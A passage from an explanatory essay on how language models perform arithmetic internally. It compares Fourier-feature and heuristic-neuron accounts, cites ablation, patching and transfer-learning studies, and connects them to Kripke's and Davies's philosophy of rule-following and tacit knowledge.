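| 150 | 0.73 | 1.50 | 2.23 |
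| 165 | 0.98 | 1.65 | 2.63 |
| 180 | 0.43 | 1.80 | 2.23 |
| 181 | 0.37 | 1.81 | 2.18 |

The wave peaks at both 62 and 162, but the linear part is too small at 62 for the neuron to respond. Both descriptions are correct. "Responds to sums from 150 to 180" describes the neuron's output, and the formula explains how the neuron computes it from a code that other neurons also use.

The example works only for sums below 200. The real neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 does so on subtraction problems in Llama3-8B, where answers go up to 300. Over that range, a neuron that followed the formula above would also respond to every answer from 235 up, so a real neuron would need at least one more term, perhaps a wave with a longer period.

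Rules about the answer, such as that a neuron responds when the sum ends in 3, also don't explain how the model computes the last digit. A neuron can compute the approximate size of a sum by adding the linear parts of the two numbers, but it can't compute the last digit so directly, because a wave in *a* + *b* isn't just a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*. Computing the last digit is essentially the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate, so calling the mechanism a bag of heuristics doesn't fill the gap in the helix account.

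Nikankin and colleagues had already allowed for some connection. An earlier study had found Fourier features in models with extra training on addition, and they called this a partial view because the models also use heuristics that rely on those features. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J neurons with inputs of a certain period often raise and lower the scores of answers with the same period. Several further results would support the idea that the accounts are compatible:

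- The labelling program gives GPT-J's neurons mostly the same labels when it uses their fitted waves in place of their real activity.
- Removing the period-2 part of the number code stops "even number" neurons from telling even from odd, but leaves range neurons largely unaffected.
- Neurons whose rules have the same period write to the same circle in the model's activity.

Other results would put the accounts in conflict:

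- Many important neurons follow rules that the four periods and a line can't produce. One neuron in Llama3-8B, for example, has the label "the answer is a multiple of 8", but the study found it on subtraction, and nobody has shown that such neurons matter much for addition in GPT-J.
- The quarter of performance missing from the wave fits depends mainly on neurons like these.
- GPT-J can still add after someone removes the helix from the activity that the rule neurons read.

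### One set of neurons for numbers, months and hours

The closest thing to a direct test used a different model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model seems to add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February, even though it represents months on a circle and could have answered by moving six places round it.

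They found the relevant directions in layer 18 by training linear maps much like the rotations in Sutter's experiments. When they copied activity from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying activity from a question about months into a sum tended to produce 14. Even for month questions the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", copying the activity into a sum produced the correct total (30 in this case) 63% of the time. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month.

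Copying activity from "six months after August" also raised the probability of 114. Feucht and colleagues suggested that the model doesn't need to track hundreds for such small sums. The periods they found range from 2 to 100 and all divide evenly into 100, so every wave has the same value at 14 and 114.

They then found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, that the model uses for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours. Each neuron's activation was periodic in the sum, and its output pointed towards the circle with the same period. The neurons fell into separate groups by period. One would expect this if neurons that look like separate remainder rules were reading and writing a common periodic code.

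The team trained its Fourier maps only on plain sums, then used them to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to one task, because a map that had merely learned the details of that task would be unlikely to work on others. But the team had to make the waves ten times their normal size, and suggested that these features alone may not fully override the model's later calculations. The result also covers only one layer of one model, which was neither GPT-J nor Pythia.

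Periodic representations of numbers don't guarantee that a model uses any particular procedure. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that Fourier structure is universal in language models' number representations, but that a linear classifier can separate the numbers only in models with certain training data, architectures, optimisers and tokenisers. Models with similar Fourier structure can therefore differ in how usable it is to the rest of the network.

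### Last digits, approximate size and carrying

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as one pathway for the rough size of the answer and another for its last digit. The case split with 500 rules divides the work in the same way. Such a method always gives the right sum if its size pathway correctly narrows the answer to ten consecutive numbers or fewer.

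*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found the same kinds of feature in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, including features for the last digit of a sum and for its tens digit. It found them in individual neurons, whereas Anthropic had used a separately trained network. The choice of basis therefore made little difference to what researchers found, at least for these features.

Baeumel and colleagues looked for separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds in Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They ranked neurons by how well their activations distinguished the sums at one digit position, then copied those neurons' activations from a source prompt to a base prompt. For example, if the base prompt is 347 + 231 (578) and the source prompt is 261 + 512 (773), copying the units neurons should change only the last digit of the answer, from 578 to 573.

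In Llama 3 8B, copying the neurons for a digit position changed the answer as intended in 51% of trials for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the figures were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. Changes to the wrong digits were much less common. Baeumel and colleagues took this as evidence of structured arithmetic and not merely heuristics. But their groups of neurons were large. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the neurons in a typical layer belonged to at least one group, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

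These main tests also left out every sum with a carry. Without carries, each digit of the answer depends only on the digits in its own column, so independent rules for each position are enough. The school method differs from such rules when the units carry a one into the tens, as in the earlier proposal to swap the units of 36 + 47 and 32 + 43. Separate digit circuits are therefore compatible with a general procedure, but these tests don't show that the model has one that handles carries.

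In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) looked directly for carries in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by training linear classifiers to read different kinds of information from each of its 32 layers. The paper describes four stages. The form of the sum, such as *a* + *b* or *a* + *a*, became readable by about layer 14. Carries and the total became almost perfectly readable by layer 19. The individual digits of the answer were clearest after about layer 28. The correct answer first became the model's top choice between layers 23 and 31.

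Yan takes this order as evidence of computation rather than memorisation, but he stresses that the evidence is correlational. A classifier can read information that the model never uses. The timing doesn't particularly favour the school method, which needs the carry from the units before it can finish the tens, because the carries at all three positions and the total became readable at about the same depth. A classifier could also detect carries in a model that had reached the total in some other way.

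Small models can learn to represent carries explicitly. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained a transformer on multiplication, using a format that helped it keep the columns apart, and found that the carry values lay along a ring in the model's activity. According to the paper, this is consistent with the heuristics found in large models, because their training text never required them to carry systematically. If so, the procedure a network learns depends partly on how its training data presents numbers, and findings about one network don't establish how another adds.

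### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

If a model's arithmetic rules depended on how a prompt looks, it might use different neurons for a word problem than for a written sum. In July 2026, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested this on Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* They gave each calculation as symbols, as Python code and as a word problem, and ranked the neurons separately for each form.

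The three lists overlapped most when they contained only the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. Once the lists were large enough, keeping only the shared neurons in the later layers preserved most of the performance on addition and subtraction. Removing the shared neurons quickly reduced performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

The team then took problems that the model got right in one form and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the addition and subtraction failures, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. This shows that the shared neurons strongly influence the answer in every form. It is weaker evidence about how the model calculates, because the copied activations may already contain the answer.

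The rule labels were less stable than the neurons. Only 53.9% of the shared neurons for addition had exactly the same set of label types in all three forms, and the average over the four operations was 30.6%. Partial agreement was much higher, and well above chance. The label isn't a fixed property of the neuron. A neuron's weights are the same for a word problem and a sum, so a changed label must come from different input, or from a small difference in activity that moves the overlap past the 0.6 threshold.

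Most of the labels also described the answer rather than the numbers being added. For addition written in symbols in Llama-3-8B, about 79% of the label assignments were for patterns, remainders, ranges or values of the result. This fits Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that GPT-J's later neurons mainly read a code for the sum. These neurons may do more to turn the sum into an answer than to add the numbers.

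### Errors in multiplication, and newer models

In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) looked at the mistakes that five small models made on 16,991 multiplication problems. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B, 92.7% of the wrong tens digits had the same parity (even or odd) as the correct digit, compared with about 44% expected from random errors. The wrong answers were also off by only 1.1% on average.

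Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks a digit's parity more reliably than its value, as one might expect from a periodic code. But a bag of rules that included "this digit is even" would make the same mistakes. The period-2 wave in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix also can't explain the result directly, because it represents the parity of a whole number, which depends only on the last digit. Qwen writes its answers one digit at a time, so it might use a similar wave for each digit, but nobody has looked inside the model to check.

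The pattern was weaker in the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B (69.5%), although it got more problems right. The pattern was absent in Llama-3.2-3B (45.2%) and Gemma-4-E2B (44.0%). Those two models got only 25% and 29% of the problems right, so their errors may have been closer to guesses. In the highest columns, Qwen3.5-2B's errors were mostly off by one, as a faulty carry would produce. The same model can therefore make different kinds of error in different columns, so a single label for its whole procedure is less useful.

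The detailed studies of neurons have mostly used GPT-J (2021), Pythia-6.9B and the Llama 3 family. Baeumel and colleagues added OLMo 2 and Gemma 2, Yan ran similar layer-by-layer tests on Mistral and Qwen models up to Qwen3-8B, and Anthropic traced Claude 3.5 Haiku. Bolton and colleagues tested newer models, but only through their outputs. None of these studies examined the internals of a frontier model released in 2026. Testing such models through their outputs requires particular care because, as Bolton and colleagues point out, commercial models often use a separate tool for larger calculations.

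## Tests by new inputs, damage and retraining

Outputs are better evidence of a network's procedure when the inputs are unlike anything in its training data. A child who has learned column addition can add numbers they have never seen, which they couldn't do if they had only memorised sums. Nikankin and colleagues apply the same contrast to language models. By this test, a network uses an algorithm for a task if it keeps giving right answers outside the range of its training.

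### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that no finite set of answers can settle which function someone is computing. Suppose a person has never added a number above 56. Their past answers fit addition, but they also fit a function Kripke called "quus", which equals the sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. For 68 and 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. If the person answers 125, that rules out this version of quus, but a version that departs from addition only at higher numbers would still fit every answer so far.

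Kripke argued that even if a person was disposed to answer 125 all along, this doesn't show that they were adding. Dispositions are finite too, since some numbers are too long for anyone to take in. People are also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry, and we can call these mistakes only if we have already decided that the person is adding, and not computing some other function that matches their slips.

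Ordinary devices compute functions like quus. An eight-bit adder that drops the last carry gives 44 for 200 + 100, because 300 − 256 = 44. Its outputs are always correct for addition modulo 256, but many are wrong for ordinary addition. To say that it adds but has a size limit, we have to rely on more than its outputs.

People usually justify this by idealizing. A pocket calculator that shows an error above eight digits still adds, they say, because it would give the right answer if it had more digits to work with. Kripke thought this assumes what it is supposed to prove. We can imagine a person with a larger brain and a longer life, but we don't know how that person would answer unless we stipulate that they would continue with the same rule. He also argued that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on the program its designers intended. An engineer can look up a calculator's specification,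 but the people who train a network specify at most the task, not the procedure.

We can make the idealization less arbitrary by asking whether the extra equipment would add new facts about the task. Extending a column adder from eight digits to nine repeats a stage the adder already has. Extending a full table from two-digit to three-digit numbers requires 990,000 new sums, which someone has to work out by another method. The lookahead adder is a less clear case because each extra position needs a longer check than any already in the circuit. Extending it repeats nothing unless we count the formula that generates the checks.

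This doesn't answer Kripke, who would ask what makes the repeated stage the *same* rule. But interpretability researchers ask the narrower question of how a given machine produces the answers it gives. The internal difference between the column adder and the table is relevant to that question.

### Where generalization gives the wrong verdict

Suppose a column adder has one error in its digit table, 14 for 6 + 7. If the digits are random, it gets 2% of two-digit sums wrong, 18% of twenty-digit sums and 63% of hundred-digit sums, because longer numbers have more columns in which 6 + 7 can occur. The adder follows one procedure throughout, and correcting that entry would fix every error. The positions of the wrong digits would show this, but the accuracy figures alone could suggest a set of rules that work on short numbers and break down on long ones.

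The criterion can't be applied when a network has been trained on every possible input. Addition modulo 59, for example, has only 3,481 pairs of inputs, so a complete table would give the right answer for all of them. Researchers therefore hold back some pairs during training, as Nanda and colleagues did when they trained on 30% of the pairs. A table of separately stored answers would not contain the other 70%, so success on those pairs is good evidence of a shared procedure.

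But generalization is also evidence about how training went. Two networks could end up with identical weights even though one trained on 30% of the pairs and the other on all of them. Only the first would have generalized, yet both would compute every answer in the same way. Generalization is therefore a relation between a network and its training data, while "algorithm" is supposed to describe the computation itself.

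A network's depth can also limit the length of input it handles correctly. For example, a network could combine a list of shuffles of five objects by replacing neighbouring pairs of shuffles, in each layer, with the single shuffle that has the same effect. Two layers can combine four shuffles and eight layers can combine 256, so an eight-layer network could be right about every list of up to 256 shuffles and fail on longer ones. Most complexity theorists doubt that any network of reasonable size with a fixed number of layers could handle every length, even with a cleverer method, but they haven't ruled it out. If they are right, and an algorithm has to work at every length, then no such network could use an algorithm for this task, however it was organized inside.

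The criterion can also count a bag of heuristics as an algorithm. The eleven prime detectors were right well beyond 999, although they are narrow rules that work independently. Accuracy on new inputs is a useful measure of how far a procedure generalizes, and researchers who agree on the inputs will get the same figure. But it can't distinguish two procedures that generalize equally far.

### A language with a hundred sentences

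Philosophers of language have studied a similar problem, in which two accounts of what a speaker knows agree about every sentence. Evans (1981), in *Semantic theory and tacit knowledge*, imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are a hundred sentences. One theory of the language could have a hundred axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another could have twenty-one, with ten for the names, ten for the predicates and one for how they combine.

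Both theories give the right meaning for all hundred sentences, so asking a speaker what they mean can't show which theory the speaker's understanding follows. Evans proposed that a speaker tacitly knows a theory if they have a separate disposition for each of its axioms. On this proposal, a speaker with twenty-one dispositions who understands "Harry is sad" and "John is happy" can also understand "Harry is happy" without hearing it first. If an injury destroys what they know about "John", they stop understanding ten sentences at once. A speaker with a hundred dispositions has to learn each sentence separately, and can lose any of them without losing another.

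*Interpreting Images*, a book chapter on whether people understand pictures in the way they understand sentences, explains that Evans required "full-blooded" dispositions. A single state of the speaker must help cause their understanding of all ten sentences about John. In a weaker sense of *disposition*, a speaker who has memorised all hundred sentences would also have one concerning "John", because they too will interpret every sentence containing "John" correctly.

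The chapter also describes Wright's (1986) worry about circularity. The disposition for "John" concerns what the speaker does given that they know the predicates, while the disposition for "is sad" concerns what they do given that they know the names. Martin Davies avoided this in 1987 by defining tacit knowledge through whole sentences. The axioms behind "Harry is sad" and "John is happy" also determine what "Harry is happy" means. On his definition, a speaker tacitly knows those axioms only if the states that cause them to understand the first two sentences are also enough to make them understand "Harry is happy".

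Davies then found a counterexample to this condition. Suppose a person's brain stores the hundred meanings in separate compartments, which happen to lie in ten rows and ten columns. Each row holds the sentences with one name, and each column holds those with one predicate. Nutrients reach the compartments along the rows and columns. If the supply to the "John" row fails, the person stops understanding all ten sentences about John. They lose sentences in the pattern that the twenty-one axioms predict, although they memorised each sentence separately.

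To exclude this case, Davies added the condition that if the person changes their mind about what one sentence means, their understanding of related sentences must change to match. In the brain with compartments, replacing the entry for "John is sad" leaves the other ninety-nine unchanged.

| How the speaker stores the language | Most sentences one fault can remove | Most sentences one revision can change |
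|---|---|---|
| A hundred separate entries | 1 | 1 |
| The same entries with shared supply lines | 10 | 1 |
| Twenty-one axioms | 100 | 100 |

The figure of 100 applies to the axiom about how names and predicates combine. *Interpreting Images* has twenty axioms instead of twenty-one because it builds this rule into each predicate's axiom, as in "'is sad' following a name means that its bearer is sad", so no single fault removes more than ten sentences. The subtitle of Davies's paper, *Can a five percent difference matter?*, refers to the one extra axiom. By the causal criterion the difference can matter, because the two arrangements would break down differently.

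One objection is that "knowledge" is the wrong word here. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of a cyclist whose path around a corner follows complicated equations that the cyclist doesn't need to know. Wright describes the opposite view, that speakers really believe the axioms, mostly without realising it. For a neural network, we can drop the word "knowledge" and keep the causal condition. The cyclist example also shows why we need that condition, because an equation can fit a movement perfectly even if nothing in the cyclist represents any of its terms.

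### What ablation can show

Ablating part of a network tests whether it loses several answers together. Damaging a separately stored answer should affect one sum, while damaging a shared entry should affect every sum that uses it.

If a network uses a bag of heuristics, damage should also make it fail on groups of inputs, because each rule covers many inputs. The size of the groups is therefore not enough to distinguish a bag of heuristics from a shared procedure. A better sign is how much damage it takes to change an answer. In column addition, the steps form a chain, so losing any step is usually enough to make the answer wrong. In a bag of heuristics, several rules can support the same answer, so losing one reduces the right answer's lead over the alternatives, and the answer changes only when that lead disappears.

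When Nikankin and colleagues switched off one type of rule, the model still answered most of the matching prompts correctly. This suggests that the rules contribute separately to the answer rather than acting as steps that depend on each other. But redundancy can produce the same result. If a network has two complete column adders, removing a step from one of them may do no harm, and the step's importance will show only when both are damaged. The Clock network that added modulo 13 also still works after losing one of its three frequencies, though one formula describes all three. A gradual loss of accuracy is therefore evidence that several components contribute to the answer, but not that they are unrelated.

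Shared components can cause the opposite error by making separate rules look like one procedure. For example, switching off the attention head that brings in the first number would harm nearly every sum in Llama3-8B, even if the later neurons stored each answer separately. The head is like the nutrient supply in Davies's example, because every later step depends on it whatever method the network uses.

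In Llama3-8B, about 45% of the neurons important for each arithmetic operation are important only for that operation, so more than half are also important for another. Removing neurons that matter for addition would therefore probably harm subtraction too. The two operations may share part of their method, or only the neurons that turn a number into an answer.

Davies's condition about revision suggests testing by changing a component instead of only removing it. Changing the digit table's entry for 6 + 7 from 13 to 14 makes the affected sums too high by 1, 10 or 11, depending on which columns contain those digits. Removing a head that supplies numbers does not produce this pattern.

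Even this test needs care because an attention head, unlike nutrients, carries information. If a researcher alters the head so that it passes on 37 instead of 36, every sum that begins with 36 will rise by one, even in a network that looks up each sum in a full table. This result correctly shows that the network has a shared way of reading its inputs. To find out whether it has a shared way of *adding*, the researcher has to intervene after the numbers have arrived and before the answer is complete. That point may be hard to locate in a language model.

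### An algorithm defined by what is easy to learn next

Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, makes a more radical proposal, which he calls the "learning aptitude definition". Under this definition, whether a network implements an algorithm depends on how quickly it learns other tasks, and it need not have parts that match the algorithm's steps.

Morrison's example is a network that turns 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10. It might double the input and add two, or it might add one and double the result. Since 2*x* + 2 and 2(*x* + 1) are equal for every *x*, no new input can distinguish these algorithms. He suggests retraining the network on 4*x* + 2 and, separately, on 4*x* + 4.

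| Original procedure | Changes to reach 4*x* + 2 | Changes to reach 4*x* + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2*x* + 2 | One: double by four | Two |
| 2(*x* + 1) | Two | One: double by four |
| Four memorised answers | Four | Four |

In the two cases that need one change, the network only has to multiply by four instead of two. A network that doubles first should therefore learn 4*x* + 2 faster, and one that adds first should learn 4*x* + 4 faster. A network that memorised its answers must change each one separately, so it should have no advantage on either task.

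In *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm* (2025), Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters tried this on 100 small networks with 101 parameters each. The networks learned 2*x* + 2 for inputs from −50 to 50. The team then retrained each network on six pairs of new tasks, such as 4*x* + 2 and 4*x* + 4, or 20*x* + 2 and 20*x* + 20. A network counted as faster on one task in a pair if its error was lower on that task than on the other for more than 60% of the batches in the first pass through the data, excluding batches after both errors had settled. The team assigned a network an algorithm only if at least five of the six pairs agreed.

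By this rule, 13 networks used 2*x* + 2, 54 used 2(*x* + 1), and 33 used neither. If each pair were a coin toss, about 22% of networks would meet the requirement, compared with the 67% that did. But the six pairs of tasks are very similar, so a network that learns 4*x* + 4 faster would probably learn 8*x* + 8 faster too. The result shows that many networks consistently learn one kind of task faster, but it is weaker evidence that this comes from an algorithm.

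Other tests didn't show the same division. Accuracy was unrelated to which group a network belonged to, both on the original range and on inputs from 50 to 150 and from 500 to 600. Linear classifiers could read both *x* + 1 and 2*x* perfectly from every layer, as expected, since each is a simple rescaling of the input. The networks' activity was about as similar between the two groups as within them. The groups' weights differed only slightly, and a classifier that tried to identify the group from the weights was right at most 65% of the time, compared with 54% for always guessing the largest group.

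Two further experiments are more relevant to the dispute about heuristics. The team trained 60 image networks to sort four shapes into two groups. A network could have one joint detector for each group, or a separate detector for each shape. Separate detectors should make it easier to learn a new grouping, because the network can already tell apart shapes that used to belong together. Retraining speeds indicated joint detectors in 29 networks and separate ones in 24. With images of three-dimensional objects, they indicated joint detectors in 20 networks and separate ones in 36. *Using transfer learning to identify a neural network’s algorithm* (2025), a conference poster by the same team, reports a similar division among networks that classified ellipses.

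### The same network under two learning rules

Morrison accepts that, on his definition, a network's algorithm depends on its learning rule and training data. To show this, his team built a tiny network by hand. It multiplies the input by 2, multiplies a constant 1 by 2, and adds the results, so anyone who looked at its parts would say it computes 2*x* + 2. With ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error, it learns 4*x* + 2 faster than 4*x* + 4. The team then added a penalty for any difference between the two weights. There is no penalty once both weights have changed from 2 to 4, but there is if only one has, and the network now learns 4*x* + 4 faster. Under the learning test, the network's algorithm has therefore changed from 2*x* + 2 to 2(*x* + 1), although its starting weights are the same.

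Even with ordinary gradient descent, learning speeds can point away from the order of a network's steps. Consider a network with one hidden neuron and no ReLU, whose output is

$$v(ux + c)$$

The network adds one and then doubles if *u* = 1, *c* = 1 and *v* = 2, and it doubles and then adds two if *u* = 2, *c* = 2 and *v* = 1. If it trains in small steps on inputs spread evenly from −50 to 50, a wrong slope adds far more error than a wrong constant. Training therefore first brings the slope *uv* from 2 to 4 by raising both *u* and *v*, while *u*² − *v*² stays almost the same. Raising *v* also raises the constant in the output, *vc*.

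| Original steps | *u* and *v* once the slope is 4 | Constant in the output | Faster task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one, then double | 1.66 and 2.40 | 2.40 | 4*x* + 2 |
| Double, then add two | 2.40 and 1.66 | 3.33 | 4*x* + 4 |

In both rows, Morrison's test assigns the algorithm that the parts don't follow. This happens because he counts changes as if 2(*x* + 1) had no multiplication before the addition, but this network multiplies *x* by 1 there. Changing that 1 to a 2 gives 2(2*x* + 1) = 4*x* + 2, so one change is enough. The learning speeds are facts about the network and its learning rule, but inferring an algorithm from them depends on which numbers in the algorithm count as adjustable.

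Morrison and colleagues present the conflict between parts and learning speeds as a dilemma. If matching parts are the final test, we don't yet have any reason to trust the learning speeds. If learning speeds are enough to show that a network implements an algorithm, a network can implement one without having parts that correspond to its steps. In a December 2025 talk, Morrison presented learning speed as a method for identifying a system's algorithm, which is easier to defend than using it to define the algorithm. The method can't be used on a system that doesn't learn, and retraining the largest language models might take too much data to be practical.

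### Measuring dependence between answers

Damage and retraining can both yield quantities that don't depend on anyone's preferred description, provided researchers first agree on a set of changes. Suppose each stored entry in an adder has an independent 1% chance of being deleted. If the adder uses a full table, with one entry per sum, 36 + 47 and 56 + 17 fail together in 0.01% of trials, as expected for unrelated failures. If it uses column addition with a digit table, each sum needs three entries, and both need the entry for 6 + 7. They then fail together in about 1% of trials, about twelve times as often as if their failures were unrelated.

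This ratio is a matter of degree, and a researcher can measure it without first deciding whether the device "really" has an algorithm. A network, however, has no labelled entries to delete, and switching off single neurons causes different faults from switching off combinations of them. A researcher can avoid choosing a basis by adding random noise of equal strength in every direction of a layer's activity, but still has to choose the layer and the strength. Noise in a layer that only reads the numbers will make sums fail together, regardless of how later layers compute them.

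Retraining allows a similar measurement. A researcher could retrain a network on some of the sums with 6 and 7 in the units place, with each answer raised by one, and check whether its answers to the rest change too. As a comparison, the researcher could teach an identical copy the same number of false sums with no digits in common. A network with a shared entry for 6 + 7 should extend the change to the untaught sums, while one with separate answers should have to learn each sum individually. The size of the difference would depend on the learning rule and the length of the retraining, so a report would have to state both.
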